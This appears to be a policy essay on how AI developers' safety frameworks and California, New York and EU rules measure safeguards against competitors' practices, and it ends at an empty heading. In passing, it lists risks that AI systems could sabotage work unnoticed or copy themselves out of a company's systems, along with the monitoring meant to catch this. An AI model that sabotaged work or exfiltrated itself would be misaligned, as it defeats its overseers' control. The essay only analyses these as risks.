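Google DeepMind's February sentence came closest to using common practice as the standard, because it referred to organisations across the field. In most of the other frameworks, the standard depends on the weakest relevant competitor. A single developer with a capable model and poor safeguards could be enough to permit weaker safeguards, even if every other company is much more careful. In the five-firm example, the firm at 90 could cite the firm at 20 to justify weakening its safeguards, provided that their models were equally capable, even though the median is 50.

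These frameworks also use comparisons with competitors mainly to allow weaker safeguards. None of the passages that Williams and colleagues quote requires a company to strengthen its safeguards because a rival has better ones.

OpenAI's promise to stay "more protective" than its competitors limits how far safeguards can fall. Suppose two companies have safeguards that score 90 and 60. If neither has made such a promise, the stronger company could drop to 50, the other could respond by dropping to 40, and they could keep undercutting each other. If both have made the promise, the stronger company has to stay above 60, and the weaker one has no weaker rival to cite as a reason for lowering its own safeguards.

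The promise doesn't set a minimum level of safeguards, however. If a third developer releases an equally capable model with a score of 20, both companies could fall to 21, far below the 80 considered adequate in the example. The promise also relies on each company judging its own safeguards fairly. If both overrate their own, they could undercut each other while each believes its safeguards are still stronger.

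The Forum has suggested that developers commit to standards at least as strict as the "current ecosystem baseline", and share enough information to make this possible. Such a commitment could stop companies from undercutting one another. But "current ecosystem baseline" is as ambiguous as "at par with peers". In the five-firm example, it could mean 20, 50 or 90.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company uses alongside the Preparedness Framework to meet legal requirements, is closer to an absolute standard. If the risk that remains after safeguards exceeds "acceptable levels", OpenAI won't release the model without further protection, even if competitors have weaker safeguards. But OpenAI still judges for itself what is acceptable. In its late-2026 post, the company proposed shared thresholds that every developer could pass only after showing that its safeguards were adequate.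 Developers could then no longer use a competitor's weaker safeguards to justify weakening their own, but OpenAI didn't specify where the first threshold should be or how a developer would pass it.

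## Anthropic's 2026 promises to match its competitors

Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. It dropped the clause that had let it lower its safeguards when a competitor's were weaker, and promised that in some circumstances it would match competitors whose safeguards were stronger. It has since revised the policy four times. The newest version appears to be *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July. When Zinner checked Anthropic's policy page in mid-November for *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), the newest item was a risk report from August.

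The company also gave up a broader promise. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without measures that "will keep risks below acceptable levels". That standard was absolute except for the competitor clause. The new policy makes no such promise that applies regardless of what competitors do.

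### What Anthropic will do alone

The policy now separates Anthropic's own plan, which covers what it expects to achieve whatever other companies do, from its recommendations for the industry. The recommendations cover what Anthropic thinks all frontier developers would have to do to keep catastrophic risk reliably low, and Anthropic won't commit to following them alone.

| What AI systems can do | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for every frontier developer |
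|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons | Keep safeguards at least as strong as its present ones | Make a strong argument that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| Replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind | Extend those safeguards to more uses, and advise policymakers | Make a similar argument about well-funded groups, probably with much stronger security |
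| Sabotage important work without people noticing | Report on the systems' abilities and behaviour, its monitoring and the overall risk | Make a strong argument that the systems won't do so |
| Automate or dramatically speed up research | Pursue ambitious security research, log all critical AI development and test models' behaviour | Make a strong argument covering state-backed attackers, the company's own staff and the models themselves |

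Anthropic expects to meet its own recommendations for known weapons and for sabotage, though it doesn't guarantee this. For automated research, it expects only to lead the industry in reducing risk, which is a relative standard.

The biggest gap between what Anthropic recommends and what it promises is in security. To address risks from new weapons and automated research, it recommends roughly Security Level 4 on a scale from the research organisation RAND, but it doesn't promise to reach that level alone. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a post for the Centre for the Governance of AI, that this level would protect a model against theft by state-level attackers.

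Some of Anthropic's plans are public goals that it doesn't treat as hard commitments, but they can still produce results. One goal was to build an internal method that finds ways around its safeguards at least as well as the hundreds of outsiders it pays to look for them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* lists this goal as completed on 6 October 2026, almost three months early, although Anthropic judged the result itself.

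### The collective action argument

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) describes AI safety as a collective action problem, in which everyone would benefit from a precaution but anyone who takes it alone loses out. Anthropic argues that if a careful developer paused while others carried on with weak safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. The company has kept this argument since, while acknowledging that the situation "has not yet arisen".

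The argument depends on how much a pause would affect everyone else. Suppose a careful company's models carry a 1% chance of catastrophe and a careless competitor's carry an independent 5% chance. If both continue, the total is

1 − (0.99 × 0.95) = 5.95%.

If the careful company pauses and nothing else changes, the total risk falls to 5%. The pause increases the total only if it pushes the competitor's risk above 5.95%, perhaps because nobody produces the safety research the competitor would have used. That could happen, but Anthropic's policy contains no estimate of the effect.

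In the post announcing the new policy, Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons for the change. Governments had been slow to act on AI safety, and tests often couldn't show whether a model had passed a threshold. For example, its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But those results weren't enough to show that the risk was high. The company had also supported a long laboratory trial, but more powerful models are available by the time such trials finish.

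Anthropic added that a company might be unable to provide the strongest safeguards alone. RAND considers its highest security level "currently not possible" and expects reaching it to require help from national security agencies. Promises to match competitors don't solve this problem, because the competitors can't provide such safeguards either. Such promises are more useful for safeguards that a company could adopt but that would put it at a disadvantage if others didn't.

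### What Anthropic promises in each scenario

An appendix to the policy describes three scenarios. In one, Anthropic leads, meaning it has or will soon have a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It must then make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay development and deployment as needed until it can.

This is close to an absolute standard, because competitors' safeguards don't affect how strong the argument must be. But the promise lasts only as long as Anthropic believes it has a significant lead. If Anthropic has a six-month lead and the necessary safeguards would take nine months to build, the promise would lapse before they were ready.

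In another scenario, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor that has a highly capable model, or will soon have one, can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. Anthropic then promises to "meet or exceed the overall risk reduction posture of these competitors" for its own highly capable models, and to delay until it does.

The remaining scenario, which Anthropic calls "general upleveling", applies when there is strong evidence that a single competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at a similar or lower cost. Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match or exceed that safeguard, but not necessarily to delay anything in the meantime. This promise doesn't depend on anyone having a highly capable model.

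The differences follow from the collective action argument. Anthropic promises to delay only when a delay wouldn't let a careless competitor overtake it, either because no competitor is close behind or because all the close ones are careful.

### Whether Anthropic's models are "highly capable"

A model is highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it crosses the threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic reaches that threshold if its models become able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five, or if the pace of AI progress doubles, plausibly in large part because of automation. Doubling means making two years' progress in one. If the usual yearly gain is ninefold, from a tripling of computing power and a tripling of efficiency, doubling the pace would produce an 81-fold gain (9 × 9) in a year.

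Zinner reports that Anthropic told investors on 10 November 2026 that it had met the threshold. It based this claim on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, it had written that it didn't think its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had met the threshold, though it was uncertain.

Anthropic's promise for when it leads its competitors also covers models it "will imminently develop", so it could already apply if no competitor is close. But Anthropic didn't say which future models it meant or when it expected them, so outsiders can't tell whether it must now delay until it can show that the risk is contained.

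### Three careful competitors and a careless one

Suppose four competitors have highly capable models, and three can show that catastrophic risk is contained but the fourth can't. Anthropic's promise to meet or exceed its competitors' safeguards doesn't apply, because it requires strong evidence that all four are careful. The promise for when Anthropic leads doesn't apply either.

Suppose the careful companies score 85, 90 and 95, the careless one scores 20 and Anthropic scores 70, where 80 is adequate. Without the careless company, Anthropic would have to delay its release until it scored at least 85. With the careless company included, Anthropic could release at 70 without breaking the promise, even though three of its four competitors are adequate. But if the careless company were far from having a highly capable model, it wouldn't count, and Anthropic would still have to match the other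 three.

The condition becomes harder to meet as more companies catch up. If Anthropic has an 80% chance of getting strong evidence that any one competitor is careful, independently of the others, its chance of getting that evidence for all of them is 51% with three competitors and 26% with six.

If every company made only this promise, they could all get stuck with poor safety practices. A company that falls behind has to delay when its competitors are all known to be careful, but if no company is careful, the promise doesn't require any of them to improve or give any of them a reason to go first. General upleveling could help them get out of that situation, because one company's better safeguard would oblige the others to try to match it, even if the rest of the industry was careless.

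Anthropic would still have other obligations in the mixed case:

- It must keep or improve its present safeguards against known chemical and biological weapons, and carry out the rest of its company plan.
- It must publish a risk report every three to six months, and acknowledge when it thinks a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if the model adds little to the risk from competitors' models.
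- If it thinks the risk from the whole industry is high and goes ahead partly because its own marginal risk is low, it must explain how its models and safeguards compare with competitors' and how this affected the decision.
- If that reasoning plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, must approve the report. Normally the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, approve it themselves.

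These obligations would make it harder to use a careless competitor as an excuse without anyone noticing. But apart from the safeguards in the company plan, they govern how Anthropic makes and explains its decision and don't cap the remaining risk. The Responsible Scaling Officer also uses judgement to interpret the policy, presumably including when deciding whether marginal risk played a "major role". The trust is also not fully independent of the people running the company. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule it.

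Anthropic can always do more than it has promised. In April 2026, it clarified that it could still pause even when the policy didn't require it. It took a similar step in November by pausing the general release of new frontier models, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

### What "meet or exceed" refers to

Without the careless company in the example, Anthropic has to meet or exceed the posture of competitors at 85, 90 and 95. This most naturally means matching each of them, which requires reaching 95. But Anthropic doesn't specify this, and the wording could also mean matching their general level, about 90, or doing no worse than the weakest, at 85.

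This ambiguity matters less here than in "at par with peers". The promise applies only if every relevant competitor can show that catastrophic risk is contained. If their arguments are sound, even the weakest competitor is adequate, and matching it would make Anthropic adequate too. A relative standard is much safer when it excludes inadequate peers.

The word "overall" leaves more room for interpretation. A company with weaker protection against theft than its competitors could claim that its better protection against misuse makes up for it. Whether that is reasonable depends on the danger, since blocking harmful requests doesn't stop someone who has stolen the model and removed the block.

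General upleveling applies to each safeguard separately, so it avoids this problem. If one competitor is best at preventing theft and another at preventing misuse, Anthropic has to try to match both, and could end up safer than either. But the limit on cost may weaken the promise. A competitor might find a security measure cheap because of how it built its data centres, while Anthropic would have to rebuild its own. Anthropic would then not have to adopt the measure, however much protection it offered.

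### How Anthropic could know what its competitors do

Anthropic admits that it often won't have enough information to tell whether a scenario applies and says it will use its best judgement. As with the older competitor clauses, it would have to judge both how capable a competitor's model is and how well the competitor's safeguards work. It hopes that companies that take safety seriously will also invest in demonstrating this clearly.

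Even an outsider with unusual access can struggle to judge capability. The nonprofit evaluator METR examined private data from Anthropic for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) and found it plausible that the company had already crossed its automated research threshold by mid-July 2026. METR agreed with Anthropic that the models at that time posed a low risk of catastrophe. Zinner adds that, by METR's calculation, the private figures implied progress at 1.97 times the earlier pace, just short of the doubling the threshold requires. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that Anthropic hadn't crossed it.

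Competitors have even less information. METR disclosed in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could speed up other AI developers. That is a sensible reason for secrecy, but competitors can give the same reason for withholding what Anthropic would need to know about them.

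Independent evaluators may help Anthropic get the "strong evidence" its promises require. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers publish how much of their research AI performs, how well they oversee AI agents and how they divide their computing power. Anthropic also plans to give evaluators from several organisations access similar to that of its own risk assessment teams. If the same evaluators worked inside several companies, they could compare safeguards without passing on trade secrets.

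Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic's old policy started from strong safeguards, which the company could lower if competitors didn't have similar ones. The new policy starts from weaker safeguards, which Anthropic strengthens if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead. With perfect information, the two policies might often lead to the same safeguards. But when nobody can tell what competitors are doing, the new policy leaves weaker safeguards in place than the old one would have.

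### Whether the new policy is a retreat

Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argues that the new policy broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions, and that flexibility is its basic design principle. Williams and Freund report that Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, also regards the move away from implied promises to pause as the biggest change.

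Williams and Freund are more sympathetic. They note that a footnote in the old policy, the competitor clause, had made all of Anthropic's commitments conditional in principle. They had also already doubted that the company would pause. But they agree that Anthropic had let people think the commitment was binding. Anthropic supports the critics on this point in its new policy, where it describes the old one as a commitment to acceptable risk "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same".

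The two researchers were at first "rather negative" about the change, mainly because they thought that dropping the promise to pause made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. They came to see it more positively because they thought that if Anthropic had kept both the promise and the footnote, it would have been tempted to claim that its marginal risk was small even when it wasn't. They preferred that the company be open about what it would really do, and they valued the new risk reports, which also cover some models that Anthropic uses only internally. They still objected that Anthropic largely grades its own work and could have promised more regardless of what competitors do, such as a minimum level of staffing for its safety goals.

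Anthropic argues that it had few honest alternatives. It could have defined the higher safety levels so loosely that complying would be easy, but thought this would undermine the policy's purpose. It also says that its existing safeguards remain in place, and Williams and Freund agree that the change weakened only its commitments about future safeguards.

The two researchers expect the new policy to influence other companies, but aren't sure in which direction. Other companies might copy its general improvements, which the researchers encourage, or they might use Anthropic's example as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without publishing more about their risks.

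Anthropic's chief executive is more confident that good examples spread. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices had attracted them. He writes that once a few recruits have done so, other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Comparison could plausibly raise standards this way, because companies compete hard for the same staff. But Amodei has an obvious stake in the claim, and a company can be interested in a practice without adopting it. He also acknowledges that setting an example works best for the company in the lead, and that being in the lead speeds up the whole field.

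## Laws that measure AI developers against industry practice

Anthropic has rewritten its own promise to match competitors, which a company can't do with a law. California, New York and the European Union now have rules for frontier developers that refer to industry practice. The two American laws require a developer to explain how it treats that practice, while companies that sign the EU's code commit to going beyond it.

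### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) took effect on 1 January 2026. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes it as the successor to SB 1047, a stricter bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. Most of its duties apply to large frontier developers, which train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

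Each covered developer must publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework has to describe how the developer "approaches" ten subjects, including "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices". The law does not clearly require the developer to adopt any of these standards or practices. A developer could probably comply by writing that it reviews other companies' practices and uses those that suit its models.

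The act doesn't define "industry-consensus best practices" or name anyone to decide when a consensus exists, so the developer makes that judgement first. The state's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation from a developer that doesn't publish a compliant framework or doesn't follow its own. The act doesn't penalize a developer for having weaker safeguards than its competitors.

By making publication compulsory, the law does force laggards to catch up, but it doesn't change what the other developers do. The legislature found that the major developers had already made safety frameworks "an industry best practice", but that not all developers reported enough.

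The act also restricts one kind of comparison with competitors. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in one of several kinds of incident. Information that people can already get elsewhere doesn't count, but only if it comes "from a source other than a foundation model" (a general-purpose AI model). A developer can point to a textbook that contains the same information, but not to a rival's chatbot. This exclusion affects which risks the developer must assess and report, but the act doesn't limit the risks themselves.

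A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. This requirement would expose a decision to weaken the framework because of a competitor. But a developer that uses a competitor clause already in its framework could argue that it has not changed the framework.

An earlier draft of the act would have required annual outside audits from 2030 to check whether developers were following their own safety protocols, according to a California State Assembly analysis. The final act does not require these audits. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that a federal law should let agencies set formal standards and hold companies to them. The group suggests drawing those standards from best practices that emerge from companies' commitments. Even this proposal starts from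 what the industry does, although an agency would choose which practices to require.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

The bill the legislature first passed set a standard that didn't depend on competitors. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation, it required reasonable safeguards and barred the release of models that pose unreasonable catastrophic risks. Industry practice had a smaller role. A&O Shearman's *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* explains that developers had to review their safety protocols every year to account for changes in their models' capabilities and in "industry best practices".

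Andrews reports in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* that the governor's version reduced the requirements after pressure from the technology industry. The amended law closely follows California's, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

The New York Assembly's text of the amendment to the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires a framework that "describes in detail how the large frontier developer handles" the same subjects, including "industry consensus best practices". "In detail" makes a vague answer harder to defend than in California, but the developer still only has to describe how it handles these subjects.

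A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can write rules to implement the act and consider further reporting requirements. It could perhaps ask developers which common practices they had rejected and why. The act does not expressly allow the office to set an acceptable level of risk. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

### The EU's two levels of practice

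Companies can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by following the European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Companies that don't follow it must demonstrate compliance by other means and may therefore face closer scrutiny, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU Releases Final Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). The act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. The Commission's AI Office is due to start enforcing them in 2026 for new models and 2027 for existing ones, according to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025).

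The Code's safety chapter covers "systemic risks", such as AI-assisted biological attacks, large-scale cyberattacks and loss of control. Its glossary defines best practice as what is "accepted amongst providers" of the most advanced models as the best way to assess and reduce these risks. It defines the state of the art as "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice".

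Signatories commit to creating and maintaining a state-of-the-art safety framework. Their model tests and risk estimation methods must also be at least state of the art. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for developers, interprets the framework commitment as a duty to "meet and exceed" best practice.

The requirement for safeguards is more flexible. They must be "appropriate", which can mean best practice, the state of the art or something newer, provided that it works. According to the Code's introduction, this will often require at least the state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. A company can therefore use ordinary safeguards on a clearly harmless model.

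The Code also prohibits a signatory from developing, releasing or using a model unless it determines that the systemic risks are acceptable, with a safety margin to allow for flawed tests and failing safeguards. This is not an absolute standard, because each company writes its own criteria for what is acceptable. The company must justify those criteria in a framework that the AI Office can read in full, but two companies could still accept very different levels of risk.

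### Why "state of the art" can pull upward

In the five-firm example (scores of 20, 40, 50, 60 and 90), suppose a practice counts as a consensus once four firms have reached it. The consensus is then at 40, while the state of the art is at least 90. If the leader improves to 95, the state of the art rises too, but the consensus stays at 40 until one of the two weakest firms scores above 40.

The difference between the state of the art and a consensus also matters when a leading firm cuts back. If the firm at 90 drops a safeguard to save money, the research behind it still exists, so the state of the art needn't fall. But a consensus on using that safeguard lasts only as long as enough firms agree.

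Industry consensus can be stricter than common practice, because companies may agree that a safeguard is best before most of them have adopted it. But they have a reason not to agree if agreeing would oblige them to pay for the safeguard. Under a state-of-the-art rule, a leading company might even gain by publishing a better method, since its competitors would have to match it.

Competitors' failures can also lead to better safety practice under the Code. A signatory must reassess its framework if accidents or near misses involving similar models suggest that its own model's risks are unacceptable.

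If nobody knows how to control a certain kind of model, a company could use state-of-the-art methods and still face an unacceptable risk. The Code's separate rule on acceptable risk is meant to stop the company from going ahead. Companies may also disagree about which practices are state of the art, so signatories must be able to explain to the AI Office why they rely on a particular practice.

### When a comparison excuses a company

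The Code lets a company skip some work if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. For example, the company doesn't have to arrange independent tests of the new model for the risk in question. The conditions are fairly strict:

- The reference model has been through a full assessment that found its risks acceptable, or was on the market before the Code's publication in July 2025.
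- The company knows enough about the reference model's design, abilities and safeguards.
- The company has no other reasonable grounds to think that the reference model's risks are unacceptable.
- The new model brings no materially different danger, scores no higher on relevant tests (apart from negligible differences) and has no known feature that would materially increase the risk.

A model from a careless rival shouldn't pass this test. A company also seldom knows enough about a rival's closed model to use it as the reference, so it will usually use one of its own. If the reference model later loses its status, the company has six months to find another or do the work it skipped. The weakest part of the rule is that models from before July 2025 can qualify without a full assessment, though this matters less as new models overtake them.

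The Code's security commitment uses a much cruder comparison. A model is exempt if its capabilities are "inferior to the capabilities of at least one model" that anyone can download, presumably because a thief gains little by stealing a model when a better one is free. But the exemption applies regardless of the open model's own safeguards, so one company can exempt every weaker model in the industry by releasing a powerful open model.

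Besides theft, the commitment covers isolating models so that they can't copy themselves out of a company's systems, and checking training data for tampering. A better free model elsewhere does little to reduce the danger of self-copying or tampering. The company must still find its model's overall risk acceptable, which limits the effect of the exemption.

Williams and colleagues also concluded that the Code seems to allow comparison with open models for security. They found it less clear whether companies may compare themselves with competitors in the same way when choosing safety measures, such as filters for harmful requests.

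| Provision | Point of comparison | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, on frameworks | Industry consensus, with no clear duty to match it | The developer. The Attorney General can enforce its framework. |
| RAISE Act as amended, on frameworks | Industry consensus, described in detail | The developer. The Attorney General can enforce its framework, and a state office can write rules. |
| EU Code, on frameworks and testing | The state of the art, beyond best practice | The developer, subject to assessment by the AI Office |
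| EU Code, on going ahead with a model | A level of risk that the developer must justify | The developer, subject to assessment by the AI Office |
| EU Code, exemption from security | The most capable model that anyone can download | The developer, subject to assessment by the AI Office |

### Who writes the industry's standards

Terms such as "industry consensus" mean little until companies agree on something, and they reach much of that agreement through the Frontier Model Forum. According to Hurwitz and Lu's *An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation* (2026), the Forum's top priority is to identify best practices and support the development of standards. The Forum already influences individual companies' frameworks. In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI both named it among the groups that inform their choice of which risks to address, according to a comparison by the Future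 of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk.

Companies helped to write the EU Code too, but they had less control over it. Independent experts, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, led the drafting. A statement published by the Future of Life Institute on the safety chapter describes several rounds of feedback from AI companies, civil society and other experts. The Commission's Henna Virkkunen calls the Code "co-designed by AI stakeholders" and "aligned with their needs" in AI, Data & Analytics Network's *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

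Companies know which tests work and what safeguards cost, so standards drafted without them would probably be worse. But if a stricter rule would raise costs for everyone drafting the standards, they may settle on what they already do. The AI Frontiers commentary *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) expects the Code to push developers towards measurably safer practices.

### Negligence claims against AI developers

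Both American laws leave other legal duties in place, so an injured person can still sue a developer for negligence if it failed to take reasonable care. Lawfare describes developers as already facing considerable liability if they carelessly build, store or release a system that injures people or damages property.

Hurwitz and Lu surveyed American court decisions on technologies from railways to digital platforms. Courts almost never treated following a standard as conclusive, and breaking one was rarely enough by itself to make a company liable. Hurwitz and Lu expect courts to treat AI standards as evidence, because these standards have appeared before the industry has settled engineering practices or much experience of accidents. Their sample was fairly small and left out unreported cases.

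A legislature can give standards more force. Hurwitz and Lu point out that under the EU's AI Act, a company that follows certain formally adopted standards is presumed to comply. American courts are unlikely to give AI companies a similar presumption unless a statute requires it.

Custom is also harder to identify in an industry with very few companies. Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the frontier as dominated by a handful of companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. If three of those five use a safeguard, a lawyer can call it the usual practice, but it loses its majority if one of the three stops using it. A court following Hand's reasoning about the tugs' radios could find that an industry so divided has no custom, and side with the more careful companies.

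Competitors' practice may be more useful as proof of what was possible. Hurwitz and Lu list feasibility among the things a standard can help prove, and a single competitor's practice may be enough to prove it. If one company has used a safeguard for a year at a reasonable cost, another will struggle to argue that the safeguard wasn't feasible. Used this way, comparison pushes companies towards the best firm's practice, even when most of them do less.

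Following accepted standards could also help a developer answer a charge of recklessness. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) predicts that emerging standards for risk analysis, outside audits and red-teaming (in which testers try to make a model misbehave) will become a baseline for other companies.

Ramakrishnan proposes a rule that would make such comparisons less important. If a model acted much like a person committing a crime or an intentional wrong, or clearly fell short of legitimate expectations of safety, the injured person could take the case to a jury without further proof that the developer was careless. The developer could still defend its conduct, but it couldn't end the case early just because the injured person had no evidence that its safeguards were worse than other companies'.

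The courts have not yet settled how much competitors' practice should count in cases against AI developers. Ramakrishnan cites several early lawsuits over foundation models, including *Garcia* and *Montoya* against Character Technologies, and *Raine* and *Shamblin* against OpenAI. In *Garcia*, a 2025 order on motions to dismiss decided whether claims could go forward, but left open whether the company took reasonable care. For the other three, he cites complaints, which contain only the plaintiffs' allegations. Predictions about the role of competitors' practice therefore rest mostly on cases about older technologies.

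### Dropping a safeguard because a rival lacks it

A competitor clause could create legal trouble for the company that uses it. Suppose a company blocks requests for help with a dangerous task, removes the block because a rival has none, and someone then uses its model to injure people. Adopting the block showed that the company foresaw the danger and that the safeguard was feasible. A company that had never considered the danger could at least argue that the danger was unforeseeable.

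*Operational Agency* (2026), an article on fault in AI systems, supports parts of this argument. It notes that courts can admit a company's safety reports and risk analyses to prove that it knew of or could have foreseen a danger. It also compares developers with the tug owners, arguing that the availability of safety logs and risk assessments creates a duty to act on them.

Under Hand's formula, a company that foresees a danger is negligent only if it omits a safeguard worth its cost. Suppose the block costs $2 million a year and originally reduced the yearly chance of a $1 billion loss by one percentage point. It prevented an expected loss of $10 million a year, so reasonable care required it. The table shows how this changes once a rival offers the same help to anyone who asks.

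| Attackers who would switch to the rival | Fall in probability from the block | Expected loss prevented | Does reasonable care still require it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 0.02 percentage points | $200,000 | No |
| 70% | 0.3 percentage points | $3 million | Yes |

The company would therefore need good evidence that attackers would switch. That defence would hardly help if the safeguard had protected the company's own users from accidents.

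A developer might also argue that a user who gets around its safeguards is the real cause of the harm. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* argues that this defence should be available only for sophisticated attacks, and that it would be unconscionable for a developer with weak safety standards to rely on it. A company that had removed the relevant safeguard would struggle to use this defence.

Evidence of a decision to reduce safeguards may be easy to find. OpenAI has promised to announce any reduction it makes under its competitor clause, and California requires developers to publish a justification for material changes to their frameworks. If a company cited a rival's weaker safeguards as its reason, that would be evidence that it knew it was weakening its own.

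But this kind of liability could also make companies less careful. Ramakrishnan warns that the threat of lawsuits discourages developers from investigating and disclosing poorly understood risks. If dropping a safeguard creates more legal risk than never having adopted it, a company may avoid trying new safeguards or recording why it needs them. Courts could reduce this problem by allowing companies to drop safeguards that go beyond reasonable care.

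### Whether frameworks bind companies or protect them

Published frameworks give courts something specific to enforce. Under a general duty of care, a jury has to work out which tests a developer should have run, but a framework may name them. A plaintiff suing a developer that left out a precaution could also use several frameworks together to show that the industry considered it necessary.

Companies write these frameworks themselves, though, and SB 53 gives them a reason to promise little. A developer can face a penalty for breaking a strict framework but not for writing a weak one that covers the required subjects. The maximum penalty for one violation is less than 0.2% of a covered company's yearly revenue. Developers could also agree on modest practices through an industry body, then defend themselves in court by citing the standard they wrote.

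Ball (2025) proposes giving private standards much more legal force. The government would authorise and oversee private bodies that certify developers who opt in, and certified developers would be protected from liability when customers misuse their models. Developers would have less legal reason to exceed common practice if that was all the certifiers required, but certifiers could require more than any competitor was doing if they set a limit on the risk that remains after safeguards.

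AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* warns that if these decisions are left to the courts, judges without deep technical expertise could shape AI development in ways they didn't intend. Courts once deferred to medical custom because of a similar worry about judging experts. Ramakrishnan defends negligence law but thinks it isn't enough on its own. He wants government bodies or neutral experts to check, before any harm occurs, that developers are properly investigating and reducing the risks.

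## Whether AI companies' safety practices have converged

A court or regulator can find an "industry consensus" on AI safety only if the companies' practices are similar enough. Their safety frameworks have grown more alike since 2024, at least in outline. But outside reviewers still grade the companies very differently, and the companies' models behave very differently in tests.

### How safety frameworks spread

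The evaluator METR introduced the idea of a safety framework in 2023, and the first company adopted one that September. METR's first comparison, in August 2024, covered three detailed frameworks, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The December 2025 edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve. Two months earlier, Williams and colleagues had counted thirteen, including one from the Shanghai AI Lab, which isn't on METR's list.

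The number of AI companies with a safety framework in late 2026 is uncertain. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers nine leading developers. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had a framework by June, while China's DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud and France's Mistral did not. Publishing a framework is therefore normal among the leading American developers but not among everyone building advanced models.

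METR looked for nine elements in the twelve frameworks of December 2025.

| Element | Frameworks that include it |
|---|---|
| Safeguards on released models | 12 |
| Oversight of how the company carries out the policy | 12 |
| A process for updating the policy | 12 |
| Security against theft of the model | 11 |
| Thresholds for dangerous capabilities | 9 |
| Conditions for halting a release | 9 |
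| A schedule for testing | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Tests designed to bring out a model's full abilities | 7 |

Six frameworks contain all nine elements: those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and the Emirati company G42. Cohere's contains four. The frameworks also overlap in the dangers they cover. Eleven cover biological or chemical weapons, but only six cover AI that automates AI research.

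### The same headings with different demands

METR's table records whether a framework contains an element, not how strict that element is. For example, it lists xAI's framework as having both capability thresholds and conditions for halting a release. But xAI says it "may utilize" the thresholds, and the Future of Life Institute's reviewers found no procedure linking a crossed threshold to a release decision and called the thresholds "effectively non-binding".

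Even the three oldest frameworks differ in how they define a dangerous level of help with biological weapons. In the versions METR compared, Anthropic asked whether a model could "significantly help" people with a basic technical background to make and use such weapons. OpenAI asked whether it gave novices "meaningful" help compared with the tools of 2021. Google DeepMind asked how much additional harm to expect compared with a world without generative AI. A model could cross one threshold and not another. None of the companies specified a numerical level of help or harm that would count.

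The institute's grades show how much the frameworks' demands vary. The five companies with a framework got B-, C+, C, C- and D. The lowest of these, xAI's D, is only one step above the D- that Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud got without publishing a framework.

The differences don't seem to be disappearing quickly. METR (2025) warned in March that some policies differed substantially from others, and repeated the warning word for word in December. METR may simply have kept the old paragraph, but it revised other parts of the document.

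### What companies borrowed from one another

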